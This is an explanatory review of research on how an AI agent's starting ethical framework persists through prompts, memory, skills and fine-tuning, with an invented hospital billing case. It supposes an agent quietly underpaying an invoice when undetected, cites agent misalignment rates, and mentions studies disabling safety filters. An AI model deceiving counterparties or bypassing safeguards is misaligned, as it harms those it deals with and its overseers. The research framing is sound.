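# How an AI agent's starting ethical framework shapes its later behaviour: prompts, training, memory and skill distillation

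## Ethical starting points and the question of what lasts

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions in steps, usually with tools and a memory that outlasts a single task. It might book travel, repair software or pay invoices. Whoever sets one up can give it an ethical framework, meaning a general account of what makes acts right, such as utilitarianism or deontology. The simplest way is to add a few lines to the agent's instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model itself, takes more work.

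Two agents that start under different ethical frameworks will sometimes act differently at first, but it is less obvious whether that difference lasts. An agent that records its own acts, draws conclusions from them and turns them into routines may reinforce its starting ethics. Experience may instead weaken the framework's influence until a utilitarian agent and a deontological one handle their work in the same way. No published study appears to have started agents under different frameworks and tracked their behaviour as they accumulated memories and wrote skills. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments on separate parts of this process, many of which concern personas, errors or safety rather than ethics.

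### Four frameworks

Utilitarianism judges an act by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* attributes the classic version to Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick. In this version, an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone, than any other available act. A benefit to one person counts as much as a similar benefit to another. Breaking a promise is wrong only because of its effects on people. An agent under this framework should attend to who gains, who loses and by how much.

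In the most familiar forms of deontology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a choice is right when it conforms to a moral norm, and some choices are forbidden however much good they would do. One may not commit a wrong even to prevent others from committing several wrongs of the same kind. An agent following this view should therefore consider what kind of act it is about to perform and which promises, duties and prohibitions apply.

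Care ethics starts from relationships and dependence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* credits the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings with making it a distinct theory in the 1980s. In care ethics, acting well means meeting the needs of particular people and maintaining the relationships that sustain them. The theorist Joan Tronto holds that this takes attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. An agent following this framework should attend to who depends on whom, what those people need and how they see their own situation.

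Virtue ethics puts character first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition to notice, value, choose and act in characteristic ways. Practical wisdom, which comes mostly with experience, is the understanding that lets someone with good intentions do the right thing in a particular situation. An agent following this framework should ask what an honest, fair or kind person would do in its place, and act for the same reasons.

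The four frameworks overlap more than their names suggest. As the same entry points out, any plausible theory addresses consequences, rules and virtues; the theories differ over which is basic. Each name also covers a family of views, so an instruction to "be utilitarian" leaves a good deal open. Some consequentialists, for example, judge general rules by their effects and then judge single acts by the rules, which often brings them close to deontologists.

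### A billing error

In an invented case, an AI agent orders supplies, checks invoices and pays them for a public hospital that is short of money. It finds that a large supplier delivered 1,200 boxes of dialysis filters at €40 a box and billed for 120. The hospital owes €48,000, but the invoice is for €4,800. The supplier audits its accounts every quarter, so it will almost certainly find the mistake.

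All four frameworks favour reporting the error and paying in full. A utilitarian agent would reason that keeping €43,200 for a few weeks gains little, while discovery would bring a dispute, perhaps a stop to deliveries, and patients who miss treatment. A deontological agent would report the error without weighing the consequences, because the hospital agreed to pay for what it received and settling a bill it knows to be wrong is a kind of deceit. A care-based agent would think of the clerk who made the mistake and the patients who rely on the deliveries, and might phone the supplier's account manager before sending anything formal. A virtue agent would correct the bill because staying silent would be dishonest.

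Now change one detail. The supplier does not audit and will never find the error.

An agent that applies classic utilitarianism to each act now says nothing and pays €4,800, because the money buys treatment for people who need it, the loss barely affects a large company, and there is no dispute to fear. The deontological agent's decision doesn't change, because the debt never depended on the audit. The virtue agent's decision doesn't change either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who deals honestly only for fear of being caught is not an honest person. An honest person therefore has the same reasons to deal honestly when that fear is gone.

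The care-based agent is harder to predict than the others. The patients depend on it most, which gives it a reason to stay silent about the error. But an exchange from Gilligan's work, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a different response. Researchers asked two children whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his ill wife. Jake weighed life against property and concluded that he should. Amy disagreed because prison would leave the wife with a new problem, and she was confident that the druggist would work with Heinz once someone explained the situation. An agent that reasons like Amy would report the error, explain the hospital's finances and ask for a discount or more time.

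In the first version of the case, a log of the four agents' actions would show almost no difference between them, but a log of their reasons would. One agent records that it reported the error because the supplier would have found out, another that it did so because the hospital owed the money. If those reasons are later used as guidance when an unaudited supplier makes the same mistake, the first favours staying silent and the second favours reporting it.

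### How an agent is built

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the language model at the centre of an agent as a stateless function, which takes in text, returns probabilities for what comes next, and keeps no memory between calls. Anything that influences an answer must therefore be in either the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its context window (the limited stretch of text it processes in that call).

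The rest of the agent is ordinary software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines the agent as model plus harness. The harness assembles each prompt, including the standing instructions (often called the system prompt), runs the tools, tracks the state of the task and manages stored skills. At the hospital, it would send the model the standing instructions, the invoice and some related old records. The model might reply with a request to look up the delivery note. The harness would then fetch the note and call the model again, repeating this loop until the agent pays, reports or hands the case to a person.

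Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$, a model with weights $\theta$ chooses an action $a_t$ based on the new input $x_t$, the current goals $g_t$, and whatever the harness retrieves ($R$) from memory $M_t$. An update step $U$ then revises the memory using the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$. A single bad entry can do damage for many steps, because memory shapes later decisions, which in turn affect what enters memory.

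Agents have several kinds of memory. An episodic record describes one event, such as the agent finding an under-billing of €43,200 on 12 March and reporting it. A semantic record drops the particulars and keeps a general fact or policy, such as "tell suppliers about under-billing". Procedural memory holds routines, such as how to check an invoice, perhaps as code. Working memory is whatever is in the context window at the moment. Du adds that most current systems manage only two of these kinds well, and that the step from episodes to general knowledge is fragile and hard to validate.

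Two further processes, reflection and skill distillation, work on the stored material. In reflection, the agent reads its memories and writes conclusions about itself or its conduct. Reflexion, a system that van Duijn and colleagues describe, calls the model in separate roles to act, score the result and write advice for the next attempt. The harness then stores the advice. Du reports that in a simulated town of 25 characters, removing reflection reduced coherent planning over several days to repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours. Skill distillation condenses experience into reusable rules, procedures or code. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each routine it has verified in the form of a runnable program and combines these programs in later tasks.

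An ethical framework can enter this machinery at several points, and it can leave traces at more.

| Part of the agent | How a framework can enter | What remains if someone deletes the framework prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fine-tuning on examples or rewards drawn from the framework; later, self-training on the agent's own output | Whatever training has put there |
| Standing instructions | A framework prompt, text that tells the agent to reason or act by the framework | Nothing |
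| Memory | Records of acts and reasons from work under the framework | The records, until the harness condenses or deletes them |
| Reflections | Conclusions the model writes with the framework in its context | The conclusions, without the text that shaped them |
| Skills | Rules or code that the agent distils from its records | The rule, often without its reason |

Prompting is the quickest of these routes. In *Ethics Training Agents*, for instance, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o distinct ethical orientations so that engineering students could argue with them. Tools don't carry a framework in the way a prompt does, but they limit which differences can show in an agent's behaviour, so a care-based agent that cannot contact the supplier cannot act like Amy.

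### What can happen to the difference

Initial divergence is the difference in behaviour between agents under different frameworks before they have gathered any experience. It can be large. In one test in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), agents had a misalignment rate of 98.7% under a utilitarian prompt and 65.6% under a deontological one.

Suppose the hospital's agents each face the same 100 billing errors, which no supplier will ever notice. The deontological agent reports 90 and the utilitarian agent reports 60, a gap of 30. After a year of work, both face the same 100 cases again. A gap of about 30 would show persistence, a gap of 50 would show amplification, and a gap of 5 would show that most of the difference had washed out.

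If the difference between the agents washes out, both might end up reporting 90 errors, or 60, or 10. They could converge because the model has returned to its default character, the manner and values it shows with no framework assigned, or because the hospital's managers praise every saving. The choice of test also matters, since 100 errors by suppliers that audit their books might have shown no gap in the first place.

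Path dependence is the lasting influence of the starting point, or of the order and luck of early events, on later behaviour. The term was already used in economics and political science when Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that it had become a trendy way of saying that history matters. He proposed more precise terms. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened before. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past, which is a much stronger claim. Page illustrated the difference with early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held the seat depended on who had held it last time, but over the long run each man held it about equally often.

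An agent's record of a billing error on Monday may change its decision on Tuesday but make no difference to how it acts a year later. An experiment in which memory alters an agent's next choice is therefore weak evidence about whether the effect lasts.

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents with memories and skills. It holds one probe task fixed, varies the tasks that come before it, and calls performance path-dependent when it changes with the content and order of that history. In a preliminary test, reordering the same tasks changed which agents ranked highest. The main experiment gave each agent a short run of helpful tasks and then a long mixed history. On coding problems, a simple agent that retrieves similar past cases scored an average of 11.5 percentage points below its early score when the later history was mostly helpful, and 18.1 points below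 when it was mostly interfering. These results measure skill, and moral conduct may well change differently, but they are a reason to distrust any difference between ethical frameworks that a researcher measures only once, early on.

### The framework or the luck of early events

Agents with the same framework can also diverge. Suppose two copies of the deontological agent each report their first billing error. The first agent's supplier thanks it, but the second supplier's software fails while processing the correction and freezes the hospital's account for a week. The second agent records the lesson that reporting errors disrupts deliveries, so it should ask management first. From then on, the copies differ because of the software failure, not their framework.

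*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how a lesson stored in memory affects an agent's later choices, using tasks with no ethical content. Each of 256 synthetic tasks offered two tools with known success rates. In a scripted earlier run, an agent had used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that failure, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool, given both the lesson and the full reliability log. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% when the memory held an irrelevant note instead.

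Most of the effect came from tasks whose log did not state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could reasonably be taken as a sign of a current fault. An unlucky failure clearly affected the later choices of six models, while any effect on the other five was small. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no comparable influence. The experiment covers one lesson, read once. But the models could check that lesson against an authoritative log, whereas an agent deciding whether to report a billing error seldom has statistics on how suppliers react, so luck may influence it more.

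Page distinguishes these two sources of difference in general terms. Sensitivity to initial conditions means that a small difference at the start grows by fixed rules. Early path dependence means that early random events change the probabilities of later outcomes without determining them. The framework is an initial condition, and the frozen account is an early random event. Comparing a single pair of agents cannot show which source produced a difference. Researchers need to run several copies under each framework, then use formal measures to compare the spread among copies that share a framework with the gap between frameworks. Van Duijn and colleagues urge repeated runs for all agent experiments, since a stray comma in a prompt or a different random seed can change the result.

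### A prompt that stays and a prompt that goes

A framework prompt in the standing instructions is sent to the model with every call, so even an agent with no memory would apply it on day 300 as it did on day 1. A difference in behaviour that lasts under such a prompt may therefore show only that the prompt is still there.

If someone removes the prompt after a month, any remaining gap in behaviour must come from memory, reflections, skills or retrained weights. This is a harder test of whether a starting framework has lasting effects than leaving the prompt in place, and the two set-ups can give different results even for the same model and tasks.

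A prompt can lose influence even while it remains in the context window. Du points out that a model's attention to any one passage weakens as the window fills, so a short paragraph on duty may have to compete with hundreds of retrieved invoices. A framework stated only once, at the start of a long session, is even more vulnerable, because many harnesses summarise older text when the session outgrows the window, and each round of summarising tends to lose rare details. Du gives the example of an order never to call the production database directly, which may survive the first summary but disappear by the third. "Treat every debt as binding" could be lost in the same way, while the records of fifty invoices handled under it remain in the memory store.

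## Giving an agent an ethical framework by prompt, and measuring the difference

A framework prompt changes a model's input but not its weights. Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to a case $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Putting a framework text $f$ before the case makes this probability $p_\theta(y \mid f, x)$. The initial divergence between two frameworks $f_1$ and $f_2$ is the distance between $p_\theta(y \mid f_1, x)$ and $p_\theta(y \mid f_2, x)$, taken over many cases.

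But any change to the text can shift those probabilities, including changes with no moral content. Measuring initial divergence is hard largely because it requires separating the effect of the framework from the effect of the wording.

### From one line to a character file

Some framework prompts are only two sentences long. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, told a model that it was a virtue ethicist AI assistant and added: "You try to take actions that a virtuous person would take." Their utilitarian prompt referred to the greatest good for the greatest number. Their deontological prompt made the rightness of an act depend on how well it follows norms, but didn't name any. The model has to supply the norms from its training, so two models could follow this prompt faithfully and forbid different things.

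Other researchers use a template with a slot for the framework. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) began their instruction with "You are an ethics expert [guided by PHILOSOPHY]" and filled the slot with ten outlooks, from utilitarianism to familial loyalty. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) casts the model as a scholar who specialises in the named framework and asks for an analysis strictly within it. Casting the model as an expert may be a weak way to give it an ethic, because a scholar of Kant can explain what Kant would recommend without intending to do it. A model in that role may behave differently when it has to carry out a task, such as paying an invoice.

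A prompt can also convey a moral outlook by example. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models answers to a moral questionnaire and told them the answers described their own moral orientation.

Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, varied the form of the instruction by writing a discussion group's norms in three ways. The first is a bare list of rules, such as "Do not pressure other members". The second adds reasons: "When minorities choose silence, the group loses its most vital information." The third describes the agent as a thoughtful, empathetic person and tells it to trust its own ethical judgement. The reasons in the second version are mostly about consequences for the group, so they give a roughly utilitarian justification for rules that a deontologist might state without one.

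The longest of these prompts is the character file. OpenClaw, a system for running agents that persist across many sessions, reads a file called SOUL.md at the start of each session and adds it to the agent's standing instructions. The file has sections for core beliefs, boundaries, tone and habits of interaction. A file like this can specify much that a label leaves open. It also combines values with tone and habits, so if two agents with different files behave differently, their ethics may not be the cause.

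### Questionnaires

The easiest way to compare two prompted models is to give both a questionnaire designed for people. Huang and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 30 items produce a score from 0 to 5 on each of five themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They gave it to three models, with and without the prompts described above. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted most under the utilitarian prompt. Those of Mistral 7B, a small open model, varied more than the others' and were lowest under the utilitarian prompt and highest under the virtue prompt. The scores of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku hardly changed. The other models in the study refused to answer large parts of the survey.

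Low scores for loyalty and purity are expected under a utilitarian prompt, because a utilitarian doesn't think either matters in itself. A model that has learned the textbook position will mark those items down, and it could do so without any change in how it would handle a billing error.

Another experiment in the same study gives reason to doubt that the questionnaire predicts decisions. Huang and colleagues had a model choose an action in each of 100 morally ambiguous scenarios, then had a second model try to talk it into the alternative over four turns. Claude 3 Haiku, which had been steady on the questionnaire, was by far the easiest to persuade. It and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B changed their original choice in almost half of the scenarios. The two experiments applied different kinds of pressure, and a sustained argument against one decision is stronger than a line of instruction. Still, anyone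 who saw only the questionnaire scores would have expected Claude 3 Haiku to be hard to persuade.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of moral prompts on answers to a different test, the Political Compass, which places a respondent on an economic axis and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. Across 12 models, answering as someone who endorses utilitarianism rather than someone who rejects it moved the result by an average of 2.35 points towards the economic right and 1.95 points towards social authoritarianism. For deontology, the averages were 1.49 points towards the left and 0.68 points towards libertarianism, and the direction varied much more between models. Because these figures compare endorsing a framework with rejecting it, adding a framework to a model that had none may well have a smaller effect.

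The way the prompt assigned the framework also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the questionnaire answers with a simple statement that the model strongly endorsed or rejected the same framework, deontology, the average social shift reversed, to 0.89 points towards authoritarianism.

### Verdicts on dilemmas

A verdict is closer to conduct than an attitude score is, because the model has to choose between options. Verdicts are also the measure researchers use most. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that all but one collected verdicts. Only 13 tested whether a prompt or similar instruction could steer a model's moral outlook.

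Ding and colleagues tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems under their ten framings. In the original problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The models had to answer yes or no to pulling the lever and explain why. Under framings based on altruism, fairness and virtue, the models intervened often and their answers were close to how the public voted. Under kinship, legality and self-interest, the models disagreed with each other. The study collected 3,780 answers, which is one for each combination of model, problem and framing, so it's hard to tell whether a change in one model's answer to one problem came from the framing or from randomness in the model's output.

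Wording can cause an even bigger error. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, reran a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which had found that an OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before answering) gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. None of the models received a framework prompt. Himmelreich put the trolley problem to four OpenAI models in four wordings, 100 times per wording. The original wording named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" One variant reversed the order of "Yes or No", another described the scene in full, and the last asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. He did the same for the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path.

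The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, which sacrifice one person to save five, for three of the four wordings.

| Model | Trolley: "Should I?" | Trolley: scene described | Trolley: "permissible?" | Footbridge: "Should I?" | Footbridge: scene described | Footbridge: "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
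| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

In the runs behind the first column, GPT-4o answered no in only about 17%, refused to answer in 21% and gave no clear answer in 48%. The wording seems to have triggered safety behaviour, which could be mistaken for deontological scruples about the lever. These apparent scruples disappeared when the question changed. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, answered yes to the trolley question even in a version that swapped the meanings of yes and no.

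A change of wording, with no ethical framework in the prompt, is enough to move GPT-4o from 14% to 99%. If a researcher had instead added a utilitarian prompt to the original question and seen the same jump, it would have looked like a strong framework effect, even though the prompt might only have stopped the refusals. Ding and colleagues reduced this problem by telling their models to answer "without evasion" and switching off safety filters where they could. Himmelreich recommends testing several wordings as a minimum, and analysing refusals instead of discarding them.

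He also found that GPT-4o's answers changed over time. On 5 March 2026, it answered yes to the original trolley question in 30% of runs. On 14 March, with the same prompt and model version, it answered yes in 14%. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software OpenAI uses to run the model. GPT-4o had no memory or experience that could explain the difference. A study that tests an agent before and after a month of work therefore also needs to test a fresh copy of the same model, with no memories, on the same days, to separate the effects of experience from changes like this one.

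A moral objection can also be confused with a preference for doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by asking each question in two versions. In one scenario, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the model must say whether to give it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the model must say whether to stop them. A model that objects to the killing should say no in the first version and yes in the second. If it says no in both, it lets the deer live in one version and die in the other. Without a framework prompt, eight models said no in both versions in between 6% and 55% of the 218 scenarios in the finished test.

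Lee and colleagues chose those scenarios by prompting five personas: a utilitarian, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist, who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each persona answered both versions of 657 ambiguous scenarios. In 218 of them, about a third, at least one persona favoured one outcome in both versions while another favoured the opposite outcome in both. That proportion gives a rough idea of how often frameworks lead to opposite conclusions.

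A scenario counted if any two of the five personas clashed, so a given pair, such as the utilitarian and the deontologist, clashed in at most a third of cases. The method may also miss some real disagreement. Many deontologists think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so one could answer no to both questions about the deer on principle. Lee and colleagues do not count such answers when they look for conflicts between personas.

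A more basic limitation of testing agents with dilemmas is that the moral problem has already been identified for them. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in their survey that made models pick out the morally relevant facts from raw information. The hospital's purchasing agent would first have to notice that 120 boxes on an invoice don't match 1,200 on a delivery note. A framework prompt might affect what an agent notices or checks, and dilemmas can't measure that effect.

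### Reasoning under a named theory

When two agents act alike for different reasons, as in the first version of the billing error, their verdicts are the same, but researchers can compare their reasoning. One approach is to classify the reasoning. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models' moral reasoning into five frameworks, based on whether it appeals to rules, outcomes, character, what one can justify to everyone affected, or mutual advantage. Another approach is to grade how well the reasoning applies a theory named in the prompt.

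*MoReBench* (2025) takes the second approach. Part of the benchmark is a set of 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, and two social contract theories, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism and David Gauthier's contractarianism. Experts in moral philosophy wrote a list of criteria for each scenario, reasoning only within the assigned theory. Each criterion has a weight between +3 (critically important) and −3 (critically detrimental). A language model then judges which criteria the tested model's reasoning meets. Reasoning that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100.

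Across 14 models, the average score was 65.9 for deontology and 64.8 for utilitarianism, but 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism. Scores varied more between models than between theories. On virtue ethics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 74.7. A weak effect from a virtue prompt could therefore mean that virtue ethics recommends acts similar to the model's usual behaviour, or that the model is bad at virtue ethics.

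These scores depend partly on how much a model writes down. In several model families, the smaller models outscored the larger ones on the main part of the benchmark, perhaps because they spelled out steps that the larger ones skipped. For closed models such as GPT-5, the judge usually saw only a summary of the reasoning. The benchmark is also designed not to grade the conclusion. When two groups of experts argued for opposite answers to the same 30 cases, their high-quality arguments scored almost the same. This is fair grading, but a model could score well under both utilitarianism and deontology while recommending the same act every time.

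None of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey checked whether a model's stated reasoning was the basis for its decision.

If an agent writes that it reported the billing error because the supplier would find it in an audit, a researcher can test that reason by removing the audit and running the case again. If the agent still reports the error but gives a new reason, it probably wasn't acting on the first one. This matters in practice for an agent with memory, because the harness may store the stated reason and feed it back as guidance whether or not it was the real one.

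### Actions in a task

Only two of the 69 papers placed models in interactive scenarios, where one choice affects what happens next. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* therefore reports a fairly rare kind of result, a 33-point gap between what agents did under utilitarian prompts and what they did under deontological ones.

Other experiments that measure actions vary the instructions without naming an ethical theory. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) had agents play this game under different system prompts. Short default prompts had little effect, while longer ones, including those from DeepSeek and Grok, made several models more generous. Overall, the agents tended towards an equal split. A utilitarian, a deontologist and a care ethicist could each endorse an equal split, so a harder case might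 show differences between frameworks that this game does not. A single round also leaves out the pressure that builds up from payoffs over repeated play.

Fukui ran more than 600 simulations of agents under social pressure, each with ten agents in a 16-turn group conversation. A scripted facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming, threats of exclusion and tests of loyalty. The agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a private monologue. Fukui compared no ethical instruction with his three versions of the norms (bare rules, reasoned rules and virtue framing), using four models in English and Japanese. Every agent also received a strong general safety prompt, so even those with no ethical instruction had some moral guidance.

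His main outcome measure was a "dissociation index":

$$DI = z(\text{monologue share}) + z(\text{protective language}) - z(\text{sexual language})$$

Each $z$ is the distance from that language's average, in standard deviations. Fukui interprets a high value as a split between private ethical processing and public behaviour, but this is open to question because two of the three terms would also rise if the agents behaved better.

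For Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese, bare rules raised the index by 0.80 standard deviations and virtue framing raised it by 0.63, both compared with no instruction. Adding reasons to the rules lowered it by 0.68 compared with bare rules. No other comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, whether for Llama in English or for GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in either language. Fukui describes the Llama result as a replication, but its data came from the earlier study that had suggested the hypotheses, so it can't independently confirm them.

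With Sonnet, two of the formats seemed to have opposite effects. Reasoned rules gave the highest index in both languages (0.66 in Japanese and 0.72 in English), and virtue framing gave the lowest (−0.88 and −0.67). With only 15 runs per condition and standard deviations around 2, these results are little more than a reason to run a larger study. The experiment does show fairly well that a pattern found with one model may not appear in another.

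Fukui also tested whether agents that repeat the language of their instructions think harder about the situation. GPT-4o mini had the highest overlap with the wording of its instructions in nearly every condition. It also scored lowest on "deliberation depth", a count of phrases that express conditions, other people's perspectives or alternative actions. In English it averaged 4 such phrases, against nearly 44 for Sonnet. Sonnet wrote about two and a half times as much, which explains part of the gap, but GPT-4o mini still scored well below it after adjusting for length. Across the 24 combinations of model, language and instruction, overlap did not correlate significantly with deliberation depth or with Fukui's two other measures of ethical processing.

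With only 24 data points, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and counting phrases is a crude way to measure thought. Even so, an agent that writes "duty" in every log entry may only be copying its prompt, and a researcher who counted such words would overestimate the effect of a deontological framework.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment that shows how strongly a full character file can shape an agent's behaviour. The researchers ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. Five of them used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same settings, and differed only in the character file. One had the default file, and the other four had the personalities of an Oracle, an Explainer, a Contrarian and a Mirror. Each agent ran about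 400 sessions.

The Explainer averaged 261 words per post or comment, the default agent 92 and the Oracle 9. The Contrarian used phrases such as "I disagree" and "however" about 33 times per 100 sentences, three times the default agent's rate. Changing the model instead of the character file produced a smaller range of average lengths, from 92 to 216 words. Changing the rules on autonomy and memory had even less effect.

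Much of this is obedience to instructions. The Oracle's file contains the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and forbids questions, and the Oracle wrote very little and asked none. No file contained an ethical framework, and no measure covered moral conduct. Each file was used by only one agent, so part of each difference may be luck. The result suggests that a detailed file, reloaded at every session, can keep agents distinct through a week of contact with thousands of others. It doesn't show whether the differences grew or shrank, because Wilson and colleagues report averages for the whole period. The agents had no permission to edit their character files, which removed one obvious way for them to change.

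### Care ethics

Care ethics is the least studied of the four frameworks as a prompt. When Seo and colleagues piloted discussion agents for engineering students, they found that simply instructing an agent to adopt an ethical perspective often produced vague or convoluted answers. Their example of such an instruction was deontological, but they replaced these instructions with detailed personas for all their agents. The care-ethics agent became Yeon-Su Song, a social welfare student with volunteering experience who stresses inclusion and tries to make sure that nobody is marginalised. The team revised the personas until pilot participants said that each agent consistently represented its perspective.

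The personas fixed the vagueness, but they make it hard to tell what care ethics contributed. Yeon-Su Song has a degree subject, an age, a gender and a writing style as well as a moral outlook, so students who found her distinctive may have been recognising a social worker rather than an ethical framework.

Other studies mostly give care ethics a minor role. Lee and colleagues based one of their five personas on Nel Noddings's version of the theory, but used the personas only to select scenarios. *Consistency Is Not Validity* includes care ethics among its five frameworks, but the system prompt contains only the label. *MoReBench* leaves it out. Yuan and colleagues report a large political shift for "Care", 5.76 points towards the economic left and 3.67 towards libertarianism, but their Care is a theme in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that concerns suffering and harm. A utilitarian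 could score highly on it, because its items don't test for attention to particular relationships.

None of these studies gave a care-ethics agent a task and measured what it did, so predictions about how such an agent would handle the billing error rest on the philosophy and on Gilligan's work. A useful first experiment would test the same agent with three different prompts (the bare label, a paragraph of Noddings's theory without a persona, and a persona like Yeon-Su Song's) and include tasks in which it can contact the people affected. If only the persona changed the agent's behaviour, the effect would probably come more from the character than from care ethics.

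## Training an ethical framework into the model's weights

Fine-tuning can make a model answer a case as a utilitarian or a deontologist would, even when the prompt doesn't describe the framework. There are two main ways to do this. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect answers that fit the framework and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a formula scores how well each one fits the framework, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

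### Answers revised to fit a constitution

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, adapted Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. A constitution here is a written list of principles. The team started from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained it to follow instructions helpfully but gave it no safety training. They then built the ethical training data in four steps:

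1. The helpful-only model answers a harmful request. Asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, it produced a list of more than 35 items, beginning with gossip.
2. A much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, receives one of the constitutions, criticises the answer in the light of it and writes a revision. It does this for three rounds.
3. The researchers pair the original request with the final revision and leave the constitution out.
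4. They fine-tune the helpful-only model on these pairs.

The last step minimises the usual loss for supervised training:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i^{*} \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a request and $y_i^{*}$ is the revised answer. The constitution influenced every $y_i^{*}$ but doesn't appear in the formula. Given only the request, the small model learns to produce answers that another model wrote using the constitution.

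The four constitutions have ten articles each. In the consequentialist one, whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, although agents may follow rules of thumb that reliably lead to good results. The deontological one forbids some acts whatever their benefits, including using a person merely as a means. The virtuous constitution draws on Aristotle and tells the assistant to judge each instruction instead of simply obeying it. The subordinate constitution adapts Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" and tells the assistant to take its goals from humans.

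All four led to a refusal in the co-worker case. The consequentialist answer cited pain to the colleague and lost trust in the team, while the deontological answer cited the colleague's inviolable dignity. The virtuous answer cited the assistant's own honesty and integrity, and the subordinate answer cited the values that keep a workplace healthy. Similarly, in the first version of the billing error, every agent reports the mistake but for a different reason. The training data therefore taught the models very similar conduct with different justifications, so the experiment is a good test of whether justifications alone can train a framework into the weights.

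Each model trained on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half revised answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests in the "broad" sets covered many categories, such as weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, while those in each "narrow" set covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The researchers screened anything about chemical or biological weapons out of the harassment set, and misinformation out of the illegal-acts set, so they could test the models on a type of harm absent from training.

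They then gave the models two tests. The first used 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. In the second, they showed the models 360 statements of moral belief and asked whether each was something the model would say. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers to both. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench and the percentage of statements on which each model's answers matched a given outlook.

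| Constitution | Harmful requests in training | Harmful answers | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue | Deference to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only) | None | 92.1 | 61 | 63 | 93 | 57 |
| Consequentialist | Broad | 7.8 | 82 | 13 | 72 | 43 |
| Consequentialist | Harassment | 18.5 | 84 | 32 | 76 | 38 |
| Consequentialist | Illegal acts | 13.3 | 75 | 56 | 86 | 45 |
| Deontological | Broad | 6.3 | 16 | 63 | 80 | 53 |
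| Deontological | Harassment | 22.8 | 35 | 96 | 89 | 53 |
| Deontological | Illegal acts | 10.2 | 60 | 94 | 96 | 55 |
| Virtuous | Broad | 4.4 | 59 | 69 | 90 | 45 |
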